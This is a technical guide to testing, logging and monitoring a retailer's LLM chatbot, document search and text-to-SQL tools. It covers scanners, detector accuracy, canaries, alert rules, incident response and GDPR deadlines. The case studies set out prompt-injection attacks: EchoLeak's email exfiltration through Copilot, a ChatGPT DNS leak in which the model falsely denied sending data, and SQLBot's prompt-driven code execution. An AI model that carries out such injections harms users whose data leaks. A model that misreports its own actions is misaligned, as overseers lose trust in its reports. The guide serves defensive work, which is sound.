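Tests that could delete data or overload the database should run in staging, a copy of the application that customers cannot reach. Staging should contain invented customers and orders, and its email and refund tools should log each action without carrying it out. It should also use the same model version, prompts, guardrails and permissions as the live application. Otherwise, passing a test in staging is weak evidence that the live application would pass it too.

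Tests in production can find mistakes that exist only there, such as a wrong permission on the live payroll folder. They need more safeguards:

- written authorisation, which Derczynski and colleagues also advise
- test accounts that own only invented data
- limits on spending and on requests per minute, and a quick way to stop the test
- a label on all test traffic, so that it doesn't distort the retailer's attack counts
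- planted documents that only the test accounts can retrieve

The retailer should also warn its model provider before testing, because the provider's service may reject the test prompts. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for one company's models for this reason.

In a replay, the retailer sends recorded requests to a new version of the application and compares its answers with the old version's. This shows how a change affects responses to real customers' wording, including any new false blocks. The team should first remove personal data from the recordings. It should also disconnect the tools so that the replay doesn't issue a second refund. Replay works best with single requests, because in a longer conversation the customer's second message replies to the old version's answer and may make no sense after the new one.

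### How a scanner works

A scanner sends test attacks automatically and checks the responses. One widely used scanner is garak, an open-source program maintained by NVIDIA. A run has four steps:

1. The tester selects probes, which are test attacks designed to reveal one kind of weakness. (They are unrelated to the probe in Anthropic's classifier.) An optional component can paraphrase or encode them.
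2. A connector called a generator sends each probe to the target and collects the response.
3. A detector decides whether the attack succeeded. Some detectors look for particular words, and others are trained classifiers.
4. The program writes a report.

Version 0.15.0 of garak can connect to almost any web service that returns text, so the retailer can test its whole chatbot application with the system prompt and guardrails in place. Garak's probes cover weaknesses including jailbreaks, encoded injections, leaks of training data, malware, false claims and attempts to send private data to outside addresses. By default, garak requests ten responses to each prompt.

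According to garak's *Reporting*, each run produces a log of every attempt, a log of successful attacks and a summary web page. The summary grades results from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), in absolute terms and relative to other recently tested models. When it combines several grades, it shows the lowest so that good results do not hide a bad one. A good relative grade may only mean that the other models were weak too. The garak FAQ warns that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared, so the retailer should compare each score with its own earlier results.

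The retailer's chatbot fails if it promises a refund, but the same promise may be correct from a returns clerk's assistant. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes how to choose tests based on what a particular system must not do. But Derczynski and colleagues state that garak does not deal with insufficient access controls, so the retailer cannot use it to check whether a shop worker can retrieve the payroll file.

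Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, leaves more of the test design to the user. The user writes a task, Inspect runs it on the chosen model, and programs called scanners examine the record of the run. The scanners can use a different model from the one under test. In the documentation's example, Claude Opus 4.7 examines GPT-5's run for refusals and for signs that GPT-5 detected it was being tested.

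It also helps to test the application with and without guardrails, to see how much they contribute. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a test that can target either a bare model or a model with guardrails. In a small demonstration by Jekels, one attack passed the input scanner with a risk score of zero, and only the model's own refusal stopped it. If the retailer had recorded this only as a blocked attack, it would not have known that its scanner had failed, or that a change of model could let the same attack through.

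### How often the success check is wrong

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined the detectors in version 0.13.2 of garak, using about 23,000 responses from three models to 25 categories of attack. Garak's default detectors, most of which use fixed rules, and an LLM judge based on Grok-4.1 labelled the same responses. The detectors and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

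To find out which was right, the team had another model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in those 22 categories without access to the earlier decisions. Measured against its labels, garak's detectors were 72% accurate and the judge was 89%. The table gives accuracy in percent for six categories.

| Attack category | garak's default check | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2.0 | 93.7 |
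| Requests for malware | 20.7 | 95.3 |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 65.7 | 92.3 |
| Encoded injections | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Instructions hidden in other text | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Replaying training data | 88.0 | 79.0 |

Accuracy was highest, at 89.9%, with 17 detectors replaced, because fixed rules were better in some categories. Replacing every detector gave 89.3% accuracy and added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14–15. Replacing only the few worst detectors raised accuracy to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents.

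The 72% probably understates garak's overall accuracy, because it leaves out the three categories where the two checks nearly always agreed. The reference labels are also imperfect; one team member labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The judge may share some of GPT-5.2's mistakes, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Even with these limitations, a detector that is right 2% of the time is unreliable.

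Erez and colleagues also report that attack success rates could vary by up to 33 percentage points depending on which check is used. They calculated this as the share of responses on which the judge and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it is a worst case. If the disagreements split evenly in each direction, the success rate would not change.

Garak's reports can adjust their confidence intervals for a detector's known errors, but an unmeasured detector is treated as perfect. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, some detectors have no measured scores, so the retailer should look up each one it relies on. If a detector wrongly counts 2% of safe answers as successful attacks, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to fail about four of every 200 tests. Somebody should therefore read every attack reported as successful and a sample of those reported as failed.

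### A test set for each application

The retailer can avoid many of these errors by designing tests whose results ordinary code can confirm. For example, if the system prompt in staging contains a canary, the code should search the answer for the canary and encoded versions of it.

To decide which tests to write, the retailer can start from the types of attacker that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish. For the retailer, these include someone who can only send messages, such as a customer; someone who adjusts each message after seeing the last response, such as a persistent fraudster; someone who controls outside content, such as a supplier; and an insider, such as an analyst.

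| Application | Test | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Requests for the system prompt or another customer's details | The answer contains a canary or an invented customer's address |
| Chatbot | Off-purpose requests, such as for medical advice or a refund promise | An LLM judge finds a breach of the written policy, and a person confirms it |
| Document search | A planted data sheet gives a false returns period | The answer repeats the false period |
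| Document search | A shop worker's test account asks about managers' pay | The search returns a payroll passage, even if the answer leaves it out |
| Text-to-SQL | Questions that need a forbidden table or column | The database runs a query that reads it |
| Text-to-SQL | A series of permitted questions about averages | The answers together reveal an invented employee's salary |
| Text-to-SQL | Questions that lead to very large queries | Time or tokens exceed five times the usual amount, or the database fails to cancel the query at its limit |

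For planted documents, the test should also record whether the search retrieved the document. If it didn't, the attack never reached the model, and the result doesn't show whether the model would have resisted it. The salary test should run within one session, across two sessions and from two accounts, since each setup may get around a different limit.

Every test set also needs legitimate requests that resemble the attacks, such as an analyst asking for an updated average after someone joins a large team. Without them, an application that refused everything would get a perfect score.

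### Regression tests, fresh tests and human red teaming

A regression test repeats an attack that worked in the past to check that the fix still holds. Jekels recommends running these tests automatically with every update and repeating each prompt, because a model can respond differently each time. The retailer could run each old attack ten times and hold back the release if any attempt exposes personal data.

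A fixed set of test prompts becomes less informative as developers patch the application against those exact prompts. Published prompts can also end up in a model's training data, so the model may learn to refuse them without becoming safer in general. A fixed test set therefore tends to overstate how well an application is protected against attackers who adapt.

Fresh tests help correct for this. Some can be new wordings of known attacks, and a separate group should stay hidden from the people who tune the guardrails. One part of garak uses a language model to write each new message in response to the target's last answer. In a test by Derczynski and colleagues, a small model of this kind got toxic replies from all seven models it attacked, although the rate was only 1.0% for GPT-3.5. The attacking model was trained on public, widely used conversations, so garak can also retrain it on attacks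 that succeeded in earlier scans.

In human red teaming, people attack the system to find weaknesses. They can notice ways to attack that no test covers, such as through delivery notes that customers type and that end up in an analyst's prompt. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak to support human assessment and argue against treating its results as a benchmark. The retailer could bring in outside testers before a major change, such as giving the chatbot a refund tool. The team should turn each successful attack into a regression test with several variations, so that a fix has to cover more than one wording.

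### What one night's results can show

Suppose 4 of 200 probes succeed on Monday night. The measured attack success rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5.0%. On Tuesday, 12 of 200 succeed, so the rate rises to 6%, with an interval of 3.5% to 10.2%.

The apparent tripling of the rate is weak evidence of a real change. If the true rate were 4% on both nights, a rise of eight or more successes would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A retailer that tracked ten kinds of attack every night would see about eight such rises a month even if the true rates never changed. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 6% would require about 375 probes each night.

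If both nights used the same prompts, the retailer can learn more by checking which results changed. Suppose Monday's four attacks worked again and eight others began to work. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time, so something has probably changed. If Monday's four stopped working and 12 others began to, the evidence of a change is much weaker, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

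In either case, the sensible next step is to repeat the test and read the newly successful attacks. A confirmed leak of a customer's address needs fixing whether or not the overall attack success rate has changed.

The intervals are also calculated as if the 200 responses came from 200 separate prompts. By default, garak generates ten responses per prompt, so 200 responses come from only 20 prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

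### Repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success, and repeated attempts make one more likely. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Attempts are often not independent. If 4 of the 200 prompts always work and the others never do, repeating a failed prompt 50 times will never succeed, but an attacker who tries 50 different prompts from the set will find a working one about 69% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better still. If the retailer locks an account after ten failed attempts, the chance of success, assuming independent attempts, falls to 18% until the attacker opens another account.

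To show the effect of persistence, garak reports a measure called hit@k. For a prompt that succeeded in c of n recorded responses, it is the chance that k of those responses, picked at random, include a success:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The program averages this over all prompts. Suppose five prompts each succeed once in five attempts. The ordinary success rate is 20%, but hit@5 is 100%, because every prompt eventually worked. If one prompt succeeded all five times and the other four never did, the ordinary rate would still be 20%, and so would hit@5.

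### A single score for operational risk

Managers may prefer one number to a page of success rates. Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, use garak to produce three scores from 0 to 10, for harm to the organisation, to users and to other people. For harm to others, the formula is

score = 10 × min(1, I × the highest total of hits × δ in any test),

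where I depends on the industry and hits appears to be the share of attempts that succeed. The weight δ is 1.1 if the harm occurs without provocation, 0.77 if the user simply asks for it and 0.44 if the user needs an advanced technique such as prompt injection. The score for misinformation replaces I with a multiplier for users' age, which ranges from 0.5 for people aged 18–29 to 1.5 for children and people over 65.

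The stated reason for the lower weights is that a user who provokes the harm shares responsibility for it. That makes sense when someone asks a chatbot for an insult and gets one, but less sense when an attacker obtains another customer's address, because that customer did nothing to provoke it. Without the industry multiplier, an injection that worked every time would score 4.4, the same as a chatbot that insulted 40% of its customers without provocation.

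The team tested the score on a chatbot that answers questions about a university's rules. The version based on Llama 2 wrote scam messages in response to 96% of simple requests and 89% of advanced ones. Its score for harm to others was 2.9, which is low risk on the paper's scale. The simple requests alone would give 7.4 before the industry multiplier. The paper rates industries as low, medium or high but doesn't print the multipliers, so readers can't fully check the calculation. It also puts finance in the low group, which seems wrong for a chatbot that could help someone impersonate a bank.

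According to the text, the formulas for harm to the organisation and to users each use the higher of two risks, but the printed equations take the lower. Under the printed equations, a chatbot that leaked confidential data in every test but had no availability problems would score zero for harm to the organisation. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied the equations would repeat the mistake in their own reports.

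The proposal rightly separates the possible victims and counts harm that nobody provoked. The retailer could keep both ideas and report the success rates themselves, with the number of tests and confidence intervals. It could also set a rule that applies regardless of the average, such as stopping a release after any confirmed leak of personal data.

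## Logging, alerts and incident response

Staff need a record of each live request to the retailer's assistant that is detailed enough to reconstruct the request weeks later, because tests can reveal possible attacks but not whether anyone has carried them out.

### What to record

Operators need to log more than the question and the answer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise logging where the model's input came from, the identifiers of retrieved documents, the arguments passed to tools, policy decisions, users' approvals, the model version and the detectors' outputs.

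A trace is the record of one request and consists of spans, each a timed record of one step. In the example trace below, an analyst asks the database tool why so many parcels arrived late last week. The right-hand column gives the matching fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for such records so different monitoring products can read them.

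| Step | What the retailer records | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 6 October 2026, 14:03:07; user 417, North analyst; session 9032 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the session; none for the user or role |
| Versions in use | System prompt 31, guardrail policy 12, permission list 8 | None |
| Input check | Injection score 0.02, limit 0.60, allowed; 18 ms | None |
| Document search | Documents D-071 (relevance 0.91) and D-033 (0.84); 35 ms | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` (optional) |
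| First model call | Model requested and model that answered; 2,900 tokens in, 74 out; 1,100 ms | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| First query | `SELECT` on orders, including delivery notes; allowed; 212 rows and their identifiers; 40 ms | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` for the SQL (optional); none for the row count |
| Check of returned rows | Injection score 0.11, limit 0.60, allowed; 90 ms | None |
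| Second model call | Same model; 9,800 tokens in, 61 out; 1,300 ms | As for the first call |
| Second query | `UPDATE` on customers; blocked because it changes data; 4 ms | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (optional), `error.type` |
| Answer | Request refused; 2.6 seconds in total | Start and end times of the spans |

An analyst only asked for information, but the model tried to change a customer's record. It had just received text from 212 orders, so staff can start by checking the delivery notes in those orders for a planted instruction. If the log contained only the question and the refusal, this would look like an ordinary failed request.

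The retailer has to add its own fields for the user, the versions and the guardrails' decisions. It also has to keep every old system prompt and policy, so that anyone who sees "version 31" in a log can look up what it contained.

The OpenTelemetry names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. They were still marked as in development there and had no official release by 21 August. The retailer should therefore record which version of the conventions each trace uses.

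*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies preparing to comply with the EU's AI Act. One is whether logging the time, model version and pipeline stage is enough to reconstruct each event and the chain of events around it. The retailer's assistant may not count as high-risk under that law, but the question is still a good test of its logs. Once a month, somebody who didn't build the system could pick a random trace and try to explain the answer from the log alone.

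Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. If the retailer kept a random 10%, it would have a 0.01% chance of keeping all four requests in a four-step leak. Without the full text, traces of 100,000 requests a day take up 500 megabytes at 5 kilobytes each, so the retailer can keep them all.

### The logs can leak too

A log of full prompts includes whatever the assistant retrieves. If a prompt contains text from the payroll file, engineers without access to payroll may be able to read it in the log. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs that contain secrets as a deployment failure, and count insiders with access to logs as possible attackers.

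OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs or outputs by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. A team that keeps the default may discover after an incident that its software did not record the prompts and answers. In the OpenAI add-on that Greptime (2026) describes, for example, developers have to turn this recording on.

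How much text the retailer keeps determines what an investigation can establish:

| What the log contains | What investigators can find out | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trace without text | Who asked, when, which documents and rows the model received, what the guardrails decided | What the user asked and what the answer revealed |
| Trace with redacted text | The subject of the conversation and most of the wording | Exact values, and any attack text that the redaction removed |
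| Trace with full text | What the user asked and what the answer revealed | What the user did with the answer afterwards |

For example, the retailer could keep traces for a year, the text of flagged requests and of a random sample of requests for 90 days, and the text of other requests for 7 days. Traces contain user identifiers, which are personal data, so the retailer needs a reason to keep them for a year.

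Redacted logs can remain partly searchable. The software can replace an email address with a code calculated from the address and a secret key, rather than deleting it. The same address always gives the same code, so staff can find every request that contained the address without seeing it. The key is essential for phone numbers, because if the code depended only on the number, anyone could calculate the codes for all possible numbers and compare them with those in the logs.

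Investigators should get access to stored text for one case at a time, and the system should log what they open. If they use a language model to read the logs, it may follow instructions that an attacker left in them.

An attacker or a dishonest employee may try to alter the log. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of the traces that locally run models leave behind, recommends chaining log entries with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. For log entry eᵢ, the software calculates

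hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and ‖ means that the two are joined. If somebody edits an old entry, every later hash stops matching. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that person cannot change.

The chain should contain a keyed hash of each stored text instead of the text itself, so that the retailer can delete old text without breaking the chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents working software for a similar tamper-evident log, but leaves open whether such logs change how organisations behave.

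### Alert rules

Some events justify an alert the first time they happen, while others are suspicious only when they occur together in one session or across many users. The limits in these examples are illustrative.

| Covers | Rule | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | A canary appears in an answer or in search results | Call the person on duty |
| Single event | The model tries to change data after a question that only asked for information | Stop the session and examine the rows it read |
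| Single event | The database refuses a query that the application had allowed | Find the gap in the application's checks |
| Session | Three blocked requests, then an allowed one on the same subject | Read the allowed answer |
| Session | Two salary averages cover groups that differ by fewer than four people | Withhold the second result |
| Population | Twenty accounts send almost the same unusual message within an hour | Treat them as one case |
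| Population | The share of blocked requests doubles compared with the same hour in past weeks | Check recent releases, then look for an attack |
| Population | There are fewer guardrail records than requests | Check whether the guardrail is down |

The rule about three blocked requests is useful because attackers often reword a message until it passes. The message that gets through is the dangerous one, and it won't appear in the list of blocked requests.

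A session rule can also add up weak signals. If event i is worth wᵢ points and happened aᵢ days ago, a user's risk score is

R = Σ wᵢ × 2^(−aᵢ/h),

where h is the half-life, the number of days after which an event counts half as much. Suppose a user triggers one two-point signal every day and the alert limit is 6. With a half-life of one day, the score never goes above 4. With a half-life of seven days, it passes 6 on the fourth day. A longer half-life catches patient attackers, but it also keeps raising alerts about honest employees whose work involves sensitive subjects.

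Visitors to the public chatbot can reset a session score by starting a new session. Grouping messages by similar wording still works when the messages come from different accounts or browsers.

Population rules need a minimum count. If the guardrail normally blocks 1% of requests, it will block about two in a quiet hour with 200 requests. About one such hour in seven will have four or more blocks by chance, so an alert triggered by any doubling would wake someone most nights. In an hour with 5,000 requests, a rise from 50 blocks to 100 is very unlikely to be chance.

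An alert should contain the rule that triggered it and the trace's identifier, but not the customer's text, because alerts often go to phones and group chats.

### Planting canaries

The live system prompt can include a canary, a random string used only to detect leaks of the prompt, just as in the staging tests. Ordinary code blocks any answer that contains the string and raises an alert.

The canary in the payroll file is an invented employee. The alert fires when that employee's name appears in the search results, so it works even if the model leaves the name out of its answer.

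The decoy record in the customer table is an invented customer with an email address that the retailer controls. The application checks for this record in the query results of any role that isn't allowed to see customers' details. If a stranger emails that address, the customer list has probably leaked, though not necessarily through the assistant. Sales reports should exclude the record so that it doesn't affect the totals.

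Canaries miss many leaks. The model can paraphrase or translate the system prompt, or repeat only a part that doesn't contain the canary string. In a file, a canary such as an invented employee appears in only one passage, so it won't show up if the worker's question matches another. The file's identifier is more dependable because it applies to every passage. The canary helps most when someone has copied the file under a new identifier.

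A canary in a database detects bulk copying much better than a single lookup. Suppose the table has N records, c of them canaries, and a query returns m records at random. The chance that it includes at least one canary is about

1 − (1 − m/N)^c.

If a query returns 1,000 random rows from a table of 500,000 customers, a single canary record has a 0.2% chance of being among them. With a hundred canaries, the chance that at least one appears rises to 18%. Copying the whole table always returns the canaries, but they can't detect a thief who looks up one real customer by name.

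Canaries also cannot detect false answers, deleted records or runaway costs, because none of these moves the planted text. The retailer should trigger each canary from a test account every month to check that the alert still works.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose the payroll canary appears in a shop worker's search results at 09:40 on a Tuesday. The details of this incident are illustrative.

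The response starts with triage, which means finding out whether the alert is real, how serious it is and whether the leak is continuing. The engineer on duty opens the trace and sees that the account isn't a test account and that a payroll passage entered the prompt. By 09:55 she knows that the worker has probably seen colleagues' salaries and that the next question could reveal more.

The responder contains the leak before anyone knows its cause. She first saves the file's index entry and permission label as evidence and suspends automatic deletion of related logs. She then removes the file from the index and clears any stored answers based on it.

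Other incidents need different kinds of containment:

| Action | When it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool | The chatbot issues refunds it shouldn't | An attacker can still get false or confidential answers |
| Revoke an account | Someone has stolen an employee's password | Sessions that are already open, unless staff end them too |
| Remove a document or database record | A supplier's data sheet or a delivery note contains instructions | Copies in caches, conversation histories and stored table descriptions |
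| Roll back | A new model, prompt or policy caused the problem | Planted data, and any old weakness that the new version had fixed |

Revoking the analyst's account after the delivery-note attack would be a mistake, because the analyst did nothing wrong and the next person to ask about late parcels would receive the same planted text.

Next, the engineer determines the scope by searching the traces for the file's identifier. The file was in the index for 12 days, and nine workers retrieved it in 14 requests. The text of nine requests still exists, and six of those answers mention a salary. The other five requests are more than seven days old, so the retailer has deleted their text and has to assume that those workers saw everything in the passages their searches returned. The engineer also searches the index for the canary, in case there is another copy of the file.

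The cause is a folder that marks everything in it as readable by all staff. Fixing it properly means correcting the folder's setting and checking every other file in it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that repairs in other incidents may involve the prompt, the guardrail policy, retrieval filters, the assistant's stored memories, the model version or tool permissions. They recommend separate written procedures for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool use, poisoning and model rollback.

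Before closing the incident, the team retests the original question and several variations from a shop worker's account. It also checks that a worker can still find the pay bands in the staff handbook. The team then adds the question to the regression tests.

### The 72-hour rule

Notification can't wait until the other steps are finished. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), unauthorised access to personal data is a breach even if the person who sees the data works for the company. Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. No notification is required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

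If the retailer became aware at 09:55 on Tuesday, it has until Friday morning. The notification should describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and what the retailer has done about it. The retailer can send these details in stages, so it shouldn't wait for a complete count. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why. When the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the retailer to tell those affected without undue delay. An outside company that processes the data for the retailer must report a breach to the retailer without undue delay.

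The rule does not cover every incident. A data sheet that gives a false returns period isn't a personal-data breach. Neither is the blocked attempt to change a customer's record, if nobody saw or changed personal data without permission. A successful change would count, because the GDPR's definition includes unauthorised alteration. The retailer must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

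### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, that let an outsider make Copilot leak internal data by sending a single email. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. The employee didn't have to click anything. When they asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, its answer included an image address containing confidential data, and the employee's software loaded the image automatically.

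Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which looked like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter then missed one link format, and the list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that could forward web requests to an outside server.

Microsoft 365 Copilot stayed vulnerable to EchoLeak for nearly five months after Aim Security reported the flaw, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft had a fix ready in April but found further vulnerabilities in May. Users were exposed for at least that long, since the flaw already existed when Aim Security found it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known injection to extract data from a production system, but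 they are describing a demonstration by researchers, not a known theft.

The email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The sources shown to the employee would therefore not have revealed the attack, but a log of retrieved documents would have, if the search software, not the model, wrote the log. A useful alert would flag answers that draw on an outsider's email and contain an address that loads automatically, even if the address is on a permitted site. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' text separate from internal documents in the prompt to prevent the attack. Checking outgoing links and images more strictly would also have helped.

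### The ChatGPT flaw fixed in February 2026

ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment that is supposed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could leave through domain name lookups, which the environment could still make. These lookups travel to outside servers, and the researchers hid data in the names.

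The attack required the victim to paste in a malicious prompt or use a customised version of ChatGPT that contained one. In the demonstration, a customised "personal doctor" sent a patient's name and medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. Investigators should therefore not treat a model's account of its own actions as evidence.

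OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. The published account doesn't say when the problem began, so the length of exposure is unknown. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

A trace of prompts and model calls might have shown the code, but not where the data went. A log of the environment's domain lookups would show that more clearly, since hidden data tends to appear as many long, unusual names under one domain. A search for copied text or a canary could easily miss the leak, because the lookups encoded the data and the attacker could ask for a summary rather than the original text. The simplest control is to block outside lookups or allow only a short list of names.

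The retailer could apply these controls to its own systems. But if its staff use ChatGPT, only OpenAI can see the lookups, so the retailer depends on OpenAI to monitor them. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research reported another hidden channel in ChatGPT, this time between different users' accounts.

### SQLBot

SQLBot, a text-to-SQL assistant, ran the SQL its model wrote without checking it. Any logged-in user could write a question that made the model produce a harmful command, according to *CVE-2026-33324 Detail*, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database published on 5 May 2026. With a PostgreSQL database, this could let the attacker run programs on the database server. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. The flaw affected every version before 1.7.1, which fixed it.

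The NVD entry doesn't state who found the flaw or whether anyone exploited it. Halo Security reports that no public exploit code exists, but NVD labels one of the entry's links "Exploit". The retailer should assume that attackers know how to exploit the flaw.

An earlier SQLBot flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-32622* (2026), became public in March. In versions up to 1.5.0, a missing permission check let any logged-in user upload a spreadsheet of business terms with hidden instructions, which could also let the attacker run programs on the server. Version 1.7.0 still ran the model's SQL unchecked, so fixing the permission check alone would not have been enough.

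A database account without the right to run programs would have stopped the worst outcome, as would a check that allows only listed operations. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a flaw published in June in Langroid, another toolkit for building LLM applications. Langroid's database agent now accepts only `SELECT` statements by default. An earlier flaw, found in the text-to-SQL library Vanna.AI in 2024 (CVE-2024-5565), also let a prompt lead to running code.

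Halo Security recommends watching PostgreSQL's logs for unusual queries. An attacker who can run programs on the database server may be able to erase those logs, so the database should send each entry to another machine immediately.

Microsoft and OpenAI could fix their services for all customers at once, but each SQLBot installation stays vulnerable until its owner upgrades it, which could take months if nobody remembers it exists. The retailer therefore needs a list of the AI software it runs, including small tools that individual teams have installed, and someone to check that list against new vulnerability notices.

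## Metrics that track safety over time

After a few months, the retailer will have a record of alerts, test results and incidents, and its managers will want to know whether the assistant is getting safer. The guardrail's error rates show only part of this, because they measure one component and the harm comes from what the whole application does.

### Detectors, applications, warnings and harm

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate model-level metrics, such as refusal rate, from system-level metrics, such as unauthorised data access, time to detection, successful rollbacks and incident severity. One kind can improve while the other gets worse. If the retailer halves its detector's miss rate in the same month that somebody copies payroll into a shared folder, the application becomes more dangerous even though the detector has improved. Attacks that a weak detector misses may do little damage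 if the application's database account can read only sales totals.

A model can produce harmless-looking text while silently changing a database query, so each metric should specify what it protects and what counts as a successful attack.

The retailer also needs to separate early warnings, such as blocked attempts to read salaries, from confirmed harm, such as a salary shown to the wrong person. Confirmed harm matters more, but the counts are small and arrive late. Even if the expected number of disclosures stays at four a quarter, the retailer will record two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance. Warnings are more common, so changes show up sooner, but a rise in blocked salary queries may be due only to bonus season.

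### Why a block rate is not an error rate

The block rate is the share of requests that a guardrail blocks, whether or not they are attacks. Out of 100,000 requests a day, one guardrail could block 95 attacks and 1,005 legitimate requests, and another could block 1,100 legitimate requests and no attacks. Both would have a block rate of 1.1%.

Pal and colleagues use block rates and shadow-mode disagreements only to choose examples for investigation, because measuring an error rate requires independently labelled requests.

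Uber also counts requests rejected for length separately. If the retailer rejected 2.1% of requests for length, as Uber did, and added them to the 1.1% blocked by policy, its total would be 3.2%. If policy blocks then fell by half, the total would drop only to about 2.7%, which is easier to overlook.

### Metrics for the three applications

| Metric | Application | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Frequency | Blind spot |
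|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed disclosures per million requests | All | Requests that gave someone data they had no right to see, times one million | All requests | Incident reports, canaries, reviewed samples | Monthly | Disclosures nobody finds |
| Forbidden promises | Chatbot | Answers that break the written policy | Answers in a random sample | Human review | Weekly | Rare breaches outside the sample |
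| Cross-permission retrievals | Document search | Searches that return a passage the user may not read | All searches | Second permission check | Immediate alert, daily total | Files with the wrong permission label |
| Unauthorised queries executed | Text-to-SQL | Queries that ran and exceeded the user's rights | All queries that ran | Database log and a separate list of permissions | Immediate alert, daily total | Secrets worked out from permitted answers |
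| Test attack success, by severity | All | Successful test attacks at one severity level | All test attacks at that level | Staging tests | Nightly and weekly | Attacks nobody thought to test |
| Cost amplification | All | Tokens or running time of a request | Median for similar harmless requests | Traces | Hourly | Many small requests |
| Monitoring coverage | All | Requests with a complete trace | Requests counted by the web server | Traces and server log | Hourly | Tools that bypass the server |
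| Detected within 24 hours | All | Incidents detected within 24 hours of starting | All known incidents | Incident records | Monthly | Incidents never found |
| Contained within one hour | All | Incidents contained within an hour of detection | All detected incidents | Incident records | Monthly | Copies that responders overlook |
| Repaired within seven days | All | Incidents whose fix passes a retest within seven days of detection | All detected incidents | Incident records and retests | Monthly | The same flaw elsewhere |

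The retailer should calculate the disclosure rate for each application as well as overall. Three disclosures among 3 million requests a month is one per million. If all three came from the database tool, which handles about 150,000 of those requests, its rate is 20 per million. If the retailer tracked only the overall rate, a busy month for the chatbot would lower it and make the database tool look safer. The report should also give the number of people affected, because one disclosure can expose one address or 5,000.

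If the retailer reviews 3,000 random requests a day and finds no disclosures in a month, the true rate could still be about 33 per million, or 100 disclosures a month. The monthly report should state how many requests the retailer reviewed.

Any fixed list of metrics will also miss new kinds of harm. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) describes how Microsoft added a harm category for disparaging, existential and argumentative answers after a journalist reported unexpected behaviour by its Bing chatbot. The paper also advises separating failures caused by attacks from those in which the model behaves unexpectedly without one. The retailer can record the cause of each incident and have somebody review those filed under "other" every month.

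### How long incidents last

The payroll leak shows why the retailer must define when to start counting. The file was in the index for 12 days before the canary raised an alert, and the engineer understood the problem 15 minutes later. If the retailer counts from the alert, it will report 15 minutes and leave out the 12 days before it.

Time to detect should run from the start of the exposure to its detection. Time to contain runs from detection until no more data can leak, and time to repair runs until the fix passes a retest. Open incidents need to appear with their current age, or the average will leave out the slowest repairs.

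Time to detect also excludes undetected incidents, so better monitoring can raise the average. If the retailer finds six leaks after two days each, the mean is two days. If a new audit then finds a seventh leak that began 90 days earlier, the mean rises to about 15 days.

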